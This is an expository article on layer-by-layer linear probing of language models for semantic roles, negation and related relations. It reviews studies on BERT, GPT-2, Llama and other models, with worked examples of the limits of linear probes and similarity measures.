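# Layer-by-Layer Linear Probing of Roles, Polarity, Cause and Time in Language Models

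## What are roles, polarity, cause and time, and how does a linear probe look for them?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network, to test whether those activations contain a given piece of information in an easily readable form. Probes of language models have found parts of speech, grammatical structure and some components of meaning. Those components include four relations: roles (who did something to whom), polarity (whether a clause affirms or denies its content), cause (what caused what) and time (what came before what). They bear on a question that Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) raise in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*: whether language models work entirely by modelling which words occur together, or also represent something of the world that the words describe.

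Probing requires access to the numbers inside a model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these models are small. The findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the input embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer uses attention to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, then transforms each vector separately with a small feed-forward network. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A twelve-layer model produces 120 hidden states for a ten-token sentence.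 Each has 768 entries in the basic version of BERT and 5,120 in Llama 2 13B.

Relations between words can only arise through this mixing. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) points out that the embedding table returns the same vectors for "the dog bit the child" as for "the child bit the dog". Any difference between the two has to come from the tokens' positions and from attention between them. Researchers give the depth at which this happens as a layer number or as a percentage of all layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 20 of 40 are both at 50%.

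BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer encoder. Each token attends to the whole sentence, and the model is trained to fill in hidden words. GPT and Llama are transformer decoders, which are trained to predict the next token. They use left-to-right attention, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The difference between decoders and BERT matters a lot for probing. In a decoder, the hidden state at "doctor" is identical at every layer in "The doctor called the lawyer" and "The doctor was called by the lawyer", because the text up to that point is the same. A classifier can't use that state to tell whether the doctor did the calling, so it needs the state at a later token, such as the verb, the second noun or the full stop. In BERT, the classifier can use the first noun, because its hidden state also includes information from the words after it. A result such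 as "roles appear at layer 8" therefore means little unless the reader knows which token the researchers probed.

### Four relations that a list of words leaves open

Roles are the parts that participants play in an event. In "The editor sent the author a contract", the editor is the agent, who acts; the contract is the patient, which is acted upon; and the author is the recipient. Swapping "editor" and "author" keeps the same words but reverses who sends the contract to whom. Two sentences form a role-reversed pair when they use the same words but swap the agent and the patient, as in the example of the dog and the child above.

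Polarity is whether a clause affirms or denies its content. In "The student who was sleeping did not answer", the main clause is negative and the relative clause is affirmative. Moving "not" into the relative clause reverses both polarities, giving "The student who was not sleeping did answer". Polarity is different from sentiment ("The film was dreadful" is affirmative despite its negative sentiment) and from truth ("Paris is not in Spain" is negative and true).

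A causal relation links a cause to its effect as a text describes them, as in "The pipe burst because the road sank." Swapping the clauses gives "The road sank because the pipe burst", which uses the same words but reverses cause and effect. A temporal relation is the order or overlap in time of two described events, as in "The guard left before the alarm rang". Swapping the clauses here reverses the order of events.

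The order in which a sentence mentions things is not a reliable guide to roles, cause or time either. "Before the alarm rang, the guard left" mentions the alarm first, though the guard left first. "Because the road sank, the pipe burst" and "The pipe burst because the road sank" describe the same cause in opposite orders. A passive sentence puts the patient where the agent usually goes. In each case, a classifier that relied on order of mention would be right on the common pattern and wrong on the variant, so a test needs both. Even a model that represented all four relations for every sentence might not represent the situation as a whole. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone picks up a key that was in a chest, which leaves the chest empty, although no sentence says so.

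### From labelled sentences to a depth profile

A study begins with sentences and labels: for each sentence, say, whether "doctor" is the agent. *What you can cram into a single vector*, a paper on sentence probing, argued for questions as plain as this one, because hidden biases in the data are easier to control when the question is simple (*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) set ten of them). The researchers run every sentence through the frozen model and store the hidden state of the chosen token at each layer. They set some of the sentences aside, preferably with nouns or constructions that do not occur in the rest, and fit one classifier per layer on the remainder. For a yes-or-no label this is ordinary logistic regression:

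P(agent | **h**ₗ) = σ(**w**ₗ · **h**ₗ + bₗ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here **h**ₗ is the hidden state at layer l, **w**ₗ is a list of weights of the same length, and bₗ is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight, adds up the products and bₗ, and predicts "agent" if the total is above zero. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Fitting the probe means choosing **w**ₗ and bₗ so that these probabilities are as close as possible to the labels of the training sentences. If there are more than two labels, each gets its own weights. For example, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which studies an eight-layer decoder trained on the board game Othello, uses a probe of this kind with 64 classes, one for each square. The depth profile plots accuracy at each layer on the sentences set aside.

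Held-out sentences are essential because a probe with 5,120 weights and two thousand training sentences can fit almost any labelling of the training set without error, even a random one. Researchers also commonly penalise large weights. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes for word forms, does this with ridge regression, which has an exact solution. It also trains a small neural network beside each linear probe to check whether the linear probe misses anything.

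Training one probe per layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on images. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, almost never rising from one probe to the next. A layer receives only the output of the layer below, so it cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio explain that the error falls because later layers put the information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of its file contain the same information, but a person can easily recognise the lion only in the photograph. In a sentence, the words and their order already determine the role of "doctor" before the first layer, and a depth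 profile shows where that role becomes easy to read. ResNet-50 was trained to predict the same labels as the probes, which pushes the error down towards the last layer. Llama is not trained to output agents and patients, so there is no reason to expect a probe's accuracy on roles to keep rising all the way to the last layer.

There are two reasons to use a weighted sum even though a larger classifier might find more. The fit cannot get stuck in an inferior solution, as Alain and Bengio note, so a difference between two layers is unlikely to be an accident of the probe's training. The better reason is that each neuron of the next layer also starts from a weighted sum of its input, so that layer could pick out whatever a linear probe can. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) accordingly describes the layer as a set of linear probes. However, a probe's failure is only weak evidence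 that the property is absent, since a model may hold it in a form that no single weighted sum reveals.

A probe's score also needs something to be compared with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks whether a score of 87.8, for example, is high. Three comparisons have become standard. A probe on the input embeddings shows how well the labels can be predicted from the words alone. A probe on an untrained model, with the same architecture and random weights, shows what the architecture and the probe can achieve when the model has learned nothing from text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the third comparison, a control task, which keeps the set-up but makes the labels arbitrary, so that the score reflects only what the probe can memorise.

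In *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, Conia and Navigli (2022) trained linear probes to predict a verb's set of roles from its vector in BERT. Combining all the hidden layers gave an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and wrong answers) of 85.7. The input embeddings gave 75.1, and an untrained BERT still gave 72.8. Conia and Navigli thought the untrained model probably scored this high because most verbs have an agent or a patient, so the probe simply learned to guess the common roles. Only about 11 to 13 points, the difference between the hidden layers and these two baselines, can be credited to what BERT had learned about context.

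A property is decodable if a probe predicts it on unseen examples better than these baselines do. Decodability does not show that the model uses the property, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of probing.

### Position and voice: an example in full

Suppose the label is again whether "doctor" is the agent. Let p be +1 if "doctor" is the first noun and −1 if it is the second, and let v be +1 if the verb is active and −1 if it is passive. The sentences are split equally among the four combinations of p and v.

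| Sentence | p | v | p × v | Role of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor called the lawyer. | +1 | +1 | +1 | agent |
| The lawyer was called by the doctor. | −1 | −1 | +1 | agent |
| The doctor was called by the lawyer. | +1 | −1 | −1 | patient |
| The lawyer called the doctor. | −1 | +1 | −1 | patient |

Neither cue alone predicts the doctor's role. The doctor is the agent in half of the sentences that begin with "the doctor" and in half of the active ones. A linear classifier that has both cues computes a·p + c·v + b, with weights a and c and a constant b, and labels the doctor the agent when the result is positive. The results are a + c + b and −a − c + b for the two agent sentences, and a − c + b and −a + c + b for the two patient sentences. Each pair adds up to 2b. To classify all four correctly, the agent sum would have to be positive and the patient sum negative, which is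 impossible because they are equal. The classifier therefore gets at least one of the four kinds of sentence wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75%. The rule "agent only if first and active" reaches that limit, with a = c = 1 and b = −1.

Logistic regression will normally do worse still. With four groups of equal size, its best fit sets all the weights to zero, so it can only guess. Adding the product p × v as a third feature solves the problem. The product is +1 for every agent and −1 for every patient, so a weight on it alone gives 100% accuracy.

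The label "patient" here is the exclusive-or of "first" and "active", because it applies when exactly one of the two holds. A network with a single layer of weights cannot compute exclusive-or, but one with a hidden layer can, as the university course chapter *Breaking Through* explains. Transformers have such hidden layers in their feed-forward networks, and other components can do similar work. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, a linear classifier can separate true from false statements only after layer normalisation rescales the vectors. Four samples are enough to show that no linear classifier can separate them before the rescaling. If a linear probe at some layer identifies the doctor's role with 95% accuracy on balanced sentences, the obvious inference is that the network has already combined position with voice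 by that layer, because the probe cannot do so itself.

However, the inference depends on a balance of active and passive sentences. English text contains far more active clauses than passive ones, and in a collection with 90% active sentences, the rule "the first noun is the agent" scores 90% without combining any cues. The inference also depends on having no third cue. In the table, "doctor" comes right after "by the" only in the second sentence, which is the one the 75% rule gets wrong. If a hidden state recorded position, voice and whether "by" came before the noun, a linear probe could reach 100% even if the network had only passed along a neighbouring word. Careful sentence sets therefore include other uses of "by" ("by the window", "by noon") and put clauses between the noun and its verb.

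A decodable role label is good evidence that the network contains the product, but weaker evidence that the network formed it to represent who did what. Language models seem to compute many such combinations, some with no apparent purpose. In the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reported that linear directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in these models. It is unsettled how common they are. In the discussion under the post, one reader who tried a different model got above 90% for each of two features but at most 75% for their exclusive-or, no better than the ceiling in the example. Another suggested that the combinations are a by-product, because two features that share parts of the network slightly disturb one another and a probe can pick up the disturbance. *Compressed Computation* (2025) takes up Marks's observation. In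 its toy model the exclusive-or was readable, but only with weights up to about three times as large as those for a single feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to use the single feature instead.

### The first probes for agents and negation

Probing predates the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on the vectors of single words. A year later, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) extended it to relations within a sentence in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*. They studied sentence vectors, which compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They based their approach on neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to find out what a person has just read. They distrusted the benchmarks of the time, including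 a widely used collection of sentence pairs in which 86.4% of the contradictions could be identified just by the presence of a negation.

To fix this, they kept the words the same and varied the relation between them. When the question is whether "professor" is the agent of "recommend", the answer is yes for "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" and no for "the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended". They also proposed, but did not run, a second task on the scope of negation, which is the part of the sentence that a "not" applies to. The professor is the agent of "recommend" in both "the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher" and "the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher", but the recommending happens only in the first.

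The experiment the three ran was close to the worked example. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 active and passive sentences to decide whether "school" was agent or patient, and tested it on 500 more. Two kinds of sentence vector that were averages of word vectors scored 48% and 49%, as expected, because an average preserves "was" and "by", and hence the voice, but loses the position of "school". Skip-Thought, a recurrent network that processes words one after another, reached 91%. If the four kinds of sentence were about equally frequent, this is well above what separate cues for position and voice could give. Ettinger and colleagues were still cautious, because a fairly crude rule about word order might be enough for sentences this simple.

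A larger study, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), showed that the caution was justified. It added relative clauses, tested on combinations of noun and verb that had not occurred in training, and varied the noun and verb in question from one example to the next. This last change ruled out a linear probe, because the classifier now had to relate the sentence vector to the words it was being asked about. A weighted sum cannot do that, for the same reason that it cannot multiply position by voice, so the study used a network with one hidden layer instead. On roles, the classifier's accuracy was only 62% to 64% for the two Skip-Thought variants and a third recurrent model, and 50%, or chance, for a fourth model, InferSent. Yet its accuracy on whether the noun came before the verb was 86% to 93% for all four, which suggests that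 the vectors kept word order but lost most of the information it carried about roles.

The models did much better on negation. The task was to decide whether a given verb was the negated one in a sentence with two verbs, with adverbs inserted so that "not" was not always next to its verb. Three of the four models scored between 97% and 99%. The researchers suspected that the networks were using a shortcut, attaching each "not" to the next verb. The fourth model's score of only 75% is consistent with this. That model, a Skip-Thought variant, takes half of its vector from a backward pass through the sentence, in which the verb comes before the "not".

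## Can a probe tell who acted and who was acted upon, and at which depth?

Transformers preserve more information about roles than the recurrent networks that Ettinger and colleagues tested. From about the middle layers of BERT and GPT-2, a small classifier can tell the subject of a clause from its object even when the meanings of the nouns suggest the opposite. It is less clear whether language models represent the agent the same way in active, passive and other constructions. Results also differ on the depth at which roles are easiest to read.

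### When word order contradicts the nouns

People rarely need word order to work out who did what. Given only the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped", anyone will guess that the chef did the chopping. A probe can also rely on word meaning, because nouns for people tend to be subjects and nouns for things tend to be objects. It would therefore score well on ordinary text even if the network ignored word order. To control for this, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef".

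They used the base version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and reused the method from their 2021 work on multilingual BERT. For each layer, they trained a classifier to decide whether a noun's hidden state came from a subject or an object. The training nouns, 864 of each kind, came from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences. The classifier was a small network with 64 hidden units. It can combine cues in ways a linear probe can't, so its success is weaker evidence of what BERT had already computed.

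Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained a classifier on the input embeddings to predict each noun's role from the word alone. They called a noun prototypical if its actual role matched this prediction and non-prototypical if it did not. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns is therefore zero at the input embeddings by definition, and the useful measurement is the depth at which it rises. In BERT's early layers, the noun's meaning still largely determined the predicted role. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns rose gradually over the first half of the network and was high only after the middle layers, while accuracy on prototypical nouns was high throughout. Because most nouns are prototypical, average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer, and a depth profile based on it would place grammatical role at the start of the network.

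In a harder test, Papadimitriou and colleagues applied the same classifiers to treebank clauses in which they had swapped only the subject and object, so that "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl". Both versions contain the same words, yet the classifiers were highly accurate on both in the higher layers, so the hidden states there must reflect word order as well as vocabulary. Results for GPT-2 and BERT were similar.

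The classifiers might still have relied on a crude cue such as whether the noun came early or late in the sentence. To test this, the three researchers scrambled the sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained new classifiers. These did no better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, although a noun's rough position was still available to them.

These experiments don't cover voice. The classifiers learned only from subjects of verbs that also have an object, which in English are almost always in active clauses. In such a clause the subject comes before the verb and the object after it, so a classifier could tell them apart if the hidden state recorded only whether a verb had already occurred. The scrambling would often have destroyed that cue too, since a noun and its verb are usually close together. The results are good evidence that word order overrides the meaning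 of the nouns by the upper layers, but they don't show that BERT combines word order with voice, which is necessary to tell the agent from the patient in the example of the doctor and the lawyer.

### Same roles or same construction

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, set roles and voice against each other. They wrote 94 base sentences in which either person could plausibly have done the deed, so that the nouns gave nothing away, and made four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the variants were:

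| Variant | Who saved whom | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | passive |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | passive |

They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, an open-weight decoder with 36 layers. All four had learned only to predict words, without later training on human feedback. To represent a whole sentence, Denning and colleagues took the hidden state of one token: the special token that BERT places before every sentence, and the full stop in the three decoders. They then compared the base sentence with each variant by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors **u** and **v** point in the same direction:

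cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before computing it, the researchers rescaled each entry using its average and spread over a large sample of English, so that a few very large entries would not determine the result.

In all four models, reversing the roles in a sentence changed the hidden state less than switching between active and passive did. For example, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". The result was strongest in BERT, where it would hold for an estimated 95% to 100% of such sentence sets, and weakest in Llama 2, with 77% to 91%. Denning and colleagues report the last layer, but the main finding held across layers, and also when they averaged the hidden states of all tokens. The role-reversed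 sentence was also closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which means almost the same as the original.

People judged the sentences very differently. In an online experiment, 117 participants rated the similarity of sentence pairs on a scale from 1 to 100. They rated the passive paraphrase as much more similar to the base sentence than the swapped version, and about as similar as the version with near-synonyms. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because being asked about similarity encourages people to think about meaning. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the models' internal states but only the participants' answers.

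### Why similarity can miss what a probe finds

Cosine similarity depends on everything in a hidden state, whereas a probe can ignore all but the part it needs. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a hidden state consists of three parts at right angles to one another. One part represents the words and has length 10. Another is +3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one. The last is +1 if the lawyer saved the author and −1 if the author saved the lawyer. The squared length of every such vector is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110, so the similarities to the base sentence are:

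swapped active sentence: (100 + 9 − 1) / 110 ≈ 0.98

passive paraphrase: (100 − 9 + 1) / 110 ≈ 0.84

The swapped sentence is the closer of the two, as in the four models. Yet a linear probe that weights only the last part would identify the rescuer every time, even though that part makes up less than 1% of the squared length. We can therefore infer from low similarity between paraphrases that roles account for little of the variation between hidden states, but not whether a probe could read the roles.

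Experiments give mixed evidence on whether roles also affect a model's output. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) repeated three psycholinguistic experiments with language models and found that the models could distinguish verbs that fit the preceding participants and their roles from verbs that did not. However, none of the models showed the selective pattern people show when predicting a verb while reading.

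### Twelve ways to say who gave the milk

Denning and colleagues saw the same limitation in their similarity measure, so they trained linear classifiers in a second experiment. Simple actives and passives were no longer enough, because a classifier could use the position of the nouns and the presence of "by". So they wrote sentences about giving in twelve constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each construction also had a version with the man and the woman swapped. They wrote fifty of these 24-sentence sets, for a total of 1,200 sentences. They call the woman in these examples the patient, although strictly she is the recipient.

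The researchers trained the classifier to predict whether two sentences from the same set had the same giver, using the difference between their hidden states. They trained it on 9,000 pairs of sentences from ten of the constructions and tested it on 200 pairs from the other two. They repeated this for all 66 ways of holding out two constructions, at every layer of every model.

Many results were better than chance (50%), but most stayed below 60%. The best came from layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, at 42% depth, where the average accuracy was probably between 59% and 67%. Even there, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were held out, and it was at chance or worse for more than a third of the pairs. Llama 2 passed 60% only at layer 1, where accuracy also varied widely. A classifier that had found the giver in a general form would not do so well on some constructions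 and so badly on others. For comparison, when the constructions differed in one or two respects, about 70% of the participants rated sentences with the same giver as more similar than sentences with different givers.

A linear classifier is also poorly suited to deciding whether two things are the same. Take two constructions, i and j, and let + and − stand for the two possible givers. The classifier assigns a pair of sentences x and y the score g(x) − g(y) + b, where g(x) is a weighted sum of the hidden state of x and b is a constant. If construction i always comes first, the scores add up as follows:

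same giver: [g(i+) − g(j+)] + [g(i−) − g(j−)] + 2b

different giver: [g(i+) − g(j−)] + [g(i−) − g(j+)] + 2b

The two totals are equal, whatever the hidden states contain. As with position and voice, the classifier must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Since it reached 99.5% in one case, construction i cannot always have come first. Still, the calculation shows that a score on this task can depend heavily on how the pairs are arranged. A probe that had to identify the giver in a single sentence might do considerably better.

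### What an attention head distinguishes

Denning and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on BERT's attention weights. Each layer of BERT has twelve attention heads, and each head calculates its own weights for how much every token draws on every other. Each of the 144 heads got its own classifier, trained on ten weights per sentence that covered the attention between the giver, the recipient, the verb and the thing given. They did this only for BERT because the other models have left-to-right attention.

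Several heads did well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11 (92% depth), reached 79% accuracy. The table compares that head with GPT-2's best layer. Pairs of constructions could differ in up to three ways: active or passive, with or without "to" before the recipient, and plain or rearranged with "it was".

| Differences between the two constructions | Hidden states, GPT-2 layer 5 | Attention weights, BERT layer 11, head 5 |
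|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 78.4% |

The head's accuracy hardly changes as the constructions become less alike. In most of the twelve constructions, it put more attention weight on the giver than on the recipient, both from the verb and from the thing given, and the weight from the recipient to the giver was higher than the weight from the giver to the recipient.

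Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract roles but give them little weight in their hidden states. That is a reasonable summary of the scores, but it would be wrong to infer that roles exist in the attention heads and are missing from the hidden states. A head has no other source of information. Its weight from token i to token j is proportional to

exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √d)

where **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are vectors of length d that the head computes from the hidden states of the two tokens, each entry being a weighted sum. If the head consistently favours the giver, the hidden states of the words must already differ in a way that makes this possible. The information may be spread over two tokens, so that it appears only when the head multiplies something from the verb by something from the noun. A linear probe on one token can miss it in that case.

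The classifier on attention weights also had more help, because the researchers had to locate the verb and the nouns in each sentence to extract those weights. The classifier on hidden states had to identify both the people and their roles from a single vector with at least 768 entries. Denning and colleagues say that roles may be readable at other tokens or in a nonlinear form.

### Reading the subject at the full stop

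In newer models, the hidden state at the full stop does encode which noun is the subject and which is the object, at least in simple sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", choosing the subject and object from 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. For three open-weight decoders, Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS 20B, they trained separate linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from the full stop's hidden state at the last layer. All three probes were highly accurate in each model. Since the same occupation can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another, information about which occupations occurred would not have been enough for the probes to succeed.

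Zhang and McCoy explain this with tensor products, an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s for storing structures in vectors. Every word has a vector **f** and every role a vector **r**. To bind a word to a role, one multiplies each entry of **f** by each entry of **r**, which gives a grid of numbers written **f** ⊗ **r**. The representation of a sentence is the sum of its grids:

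T = **f**(actor) ⊗ **r**(subject) + **f**(see) ⊗ **r**(verb) + **f**(chef) ⊗ **r**(object)

Reading the subject requires a vector **u** whose dot product with **r**(subject) is 1 and with the other two role vectors is 0. Such a vector exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying the grid by **u** removes the verb and the object and leaves **f**(actor). Each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the entries of T, so a linear probe can learn this operation.

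To test the idea, Zhang and McCoy fitted sums of this kind to the models' hidden states, using a linear transformation to match their size. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in the language models and more than 90% in three models built to turn sentences into vectors. They then calculated the weights of new probes from the fitted vectors, without training on labels. These probes were about as accurate as the trained ones, as expected if the states have the proposed structure. Zhang and McCoy also changed the word bound to a role inside GPT-OSS and two other models to test whether the models use the binding.

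However, every sentence they probed puts the agent first and the patient last, so a probe for "subject" could equally be detecting the first noun. The accuracy of the probes cannot show whether the models represent roles, positions or both. This ambiguity also removes much of the apparent conflict with Denning and colleagues, whose classifiers had to recognise the same giver at the beginning of one sentence and at the end of another.

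### Roles as answers to questions

The remaining evidence on depth comes from ordinary text. Griffiths and Musolesi used QA-SRL, a collection in which the role labels take the form of questions about a verb. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?" and the answer is "the dog". Another is "Where did someone take a walk?". The model reads the question, a separator and then the sentence. The probe consists of two lists of weights. One gives each token a score as the start of the answer and the other a score as its end:

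start score of token t = **w**(start) · **h**ₜ

where **h**ₜ is the token's hidden state. F1 measures how far the words between the chosen start and end overlap with the correct answer.

Because the probe compares scores across tokens, it can work in a decoder even though the first noun's hidden state contains no information about the words after it. Suppose the question is "Who bit someone?" and the sentence is either "The dog bit the child" or "The dog was bitten by the child". The score for "dog" is the same in both sentences, but the probe can still be right both times if "child" scores lower than "dog" in the first and higher in the second.

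Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small decoders from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They compared a probe on the frozen layers with an untrained network and with one whose parameters could all adapt to the task. The figures are F1 scores averaged over five runs.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Number of layers | Untrained | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
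| 0.4 million | 2 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 4 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 6 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 8 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict text added 12 to 19 points. Fine-tuning added another 8 in the smallest model and 21 in the largest. Learning from text accounted for 60% of the total improvement over the untrained network in the smallest model but only 47% in the largest, because the larger models gained more from fine-tuning.

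A weakness of this comparison is that only the layers were frozen. The input embeddings could still change while the probe was trained, because the separator had never been used as one before. In a stricter version, Griffiths and Musolesi froze all the embeddings except the separator's. The advantage over an untrained network then shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was indistinguishable from zero in the two smaller ones. Most of the original 12 to 19 points therefore depended on adapting the embeddings to the task. They reply that a single trainable token is too narrow a channel for the smallest models. They also trained probes on each layer of the unaltered networks. These reached only 10% to 26% F1, but the layers stayed about 10 points ahead of the embeddings, so the layers do contribute something.

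QA-SRL is also an easier test of roles than it seems. A probe can answer many of its questions from the kind of word alone, since "where" calls for a place and "who" for a person. In most of the dataset's sentences, the nouns also suggest the right roles. Denning and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that used natural text to find role labels in BERT's layers.

### Neurons for agents and neurons for times

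Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular roles. They searched the feed-forward networks for activity patterns that differed between roles and picked out the neurons that contributed most to each pattern. They then set the weights of the neurons for one role, such as agent, to zero, fine-tuned the model and measured its F1 on questions about that role.

Removing the agent neurons lowered this score by 2 to 3 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing the time neurons lowered the score on time questions by 2.4 to 4.9 points at all four sizes. Griffiths and Musolesi take this to mean that larger models spread information about agents over more neurons, some of which interfere with one another, while the time neurons stay important.

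These numbers come from one run per model and role, and the intact models scored only 2% to 8% F1 on the questions used, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The finding about agents is better supported, because Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test five times on existing models, with randomly chosen neurons as a control and no fine-tuning after the removal. Removing the agent neurons lowered GPT-2 Small's score by 9.4 points and GPT-2 Medium's by 0.8. In Pythia, a family of open-weight decoders made for research, the 70-million-parameter model lost 8.3 points, while the 410-million-parameter model gained 0.5, which is within the margin of error.

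The evidence for the time neurons was weaker. Removing them lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 3.9 points but GPT-2 Small's by only 0.5, which is within the margin of error. "Time" here means a phrase such as "yesterday" or "during the meeting" that says when something happened. A neuron that responds to such phrases does not necessarily represent which of two events came first.

### No common depth

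Nobody has found a layer at which roles reliably become readable. Griffiths and Musolesi got their best results at these depths:

| Model | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 17% |
| Pythia-160M | 33% |
| Pythia-410M | 42% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71% |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% |

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are similar in size and both have twelve layers, but the probe works best at layer 11 in GPT-2 Small and layer 4 in Pythia-160M. As model size increases, the best layer moves deeper in Pythia and closer to the start in GPT-2. The families' different training text may be part of the reason, but two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

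Even within a single model, the best layer depends on the method. In GPT-2 Small, the QA-SRL probes, which identify the answer to a question about the verb, did best at layer 11, while Denning and colleagues' classifiers did best at layer 5. The QA-SRL probes used every word of the sentence, after the model had processed the question. Denning and colleagues' classifiers used only the full stop, with no question, and compared two sentences. The best layer is also weak evidence of where role information first appears, since accuracy can be nearly as high at many other layers.

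The effect of model size is also unsettled. On QA-SRL, larger models did better within each family that Griffiths and Musolesi built or tested in detail. For GPT-2, F1 at the best layer rose from 31.2% to 35.1%. Denning and colleagues found no such improvement when probing at the full stop, even though Llama 2 and Persimmon are about sixty times the size of GPT-2 Small. Zhang and McCoy's probes worked well in models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, but the sentences all had the same construction.

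None of the four studies includes the most direct experiment, which would train a linear probe at each layer of a current decoder to predict whether a given noun is the agent. The training set would have equal numbers of active and passive sentences, with nouns that fit either role, and the test set would use new constructions and nouns. If the probe succeeded, the case for a general representation of agents would be much stronger than it is on the existing results.

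## Are recipients and finer differences between roles decodable?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a linear probe can tell a recipient from a patient or from a mere destination. Existing studies address the question indirectly, mostly through the dative alternation, which is the choice between two English constructions for giving and sending. The recipient comes right after the verb in the double-object construction ("I sent London the letter") and last, after "to", in the prepositional construction ("I sent the letter to London").

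The two sentences differ slightly in meaning. The double-object construction normally describes a change of possession, so the noun after the verb must refer to someone who can own something. "London" then suggests a person with that name or an office in the city. The prepositional construction can also describe simple movement, in which case London is just the letter's destination, which linguists call the goal. The alternation is a good test because the noun stays the same, so its input embedding can't explain a difference in how a model represents it.

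### The same name as a person and as a place

Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to demonstrate a software tool in *semantic-features*. They studied twelve-layer versions of BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They left out decoders such as GPT-2 because those models use left-to-right attention.

The method relies on words that people have rated from 0 to 6 on features such as having human-like intentions. For each layer, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict a word's ratings from its average hidden state in a large collection of British texts. They then applied the network to the hidden state of "London" in the two sentences. At layer 8 of BERT (67% depth), the predicted ratings included these:

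| Feature | "I sent London the letter" | "I sent the letter to London" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves like a living thing | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Has human-like intentions | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Can speak | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Has a fixed location on a map | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| Brings a setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

Every feature shifts in the expected direction, although even in the double-object sentence "London" remains more like a place than a person.

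In a larger test, Ranganathan and colleagues combined fifteen ambiguous names, such as "Jordan" and "Dakota", with six verbs and five senders to make 450 sentence pairs. In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and layer, the names were on average more person-like in the double-object construction and more place-like in the prepositional one. The shift was particularly large in layers 6 to 9, at 50% to 75% depth, and smaller in the last layer.

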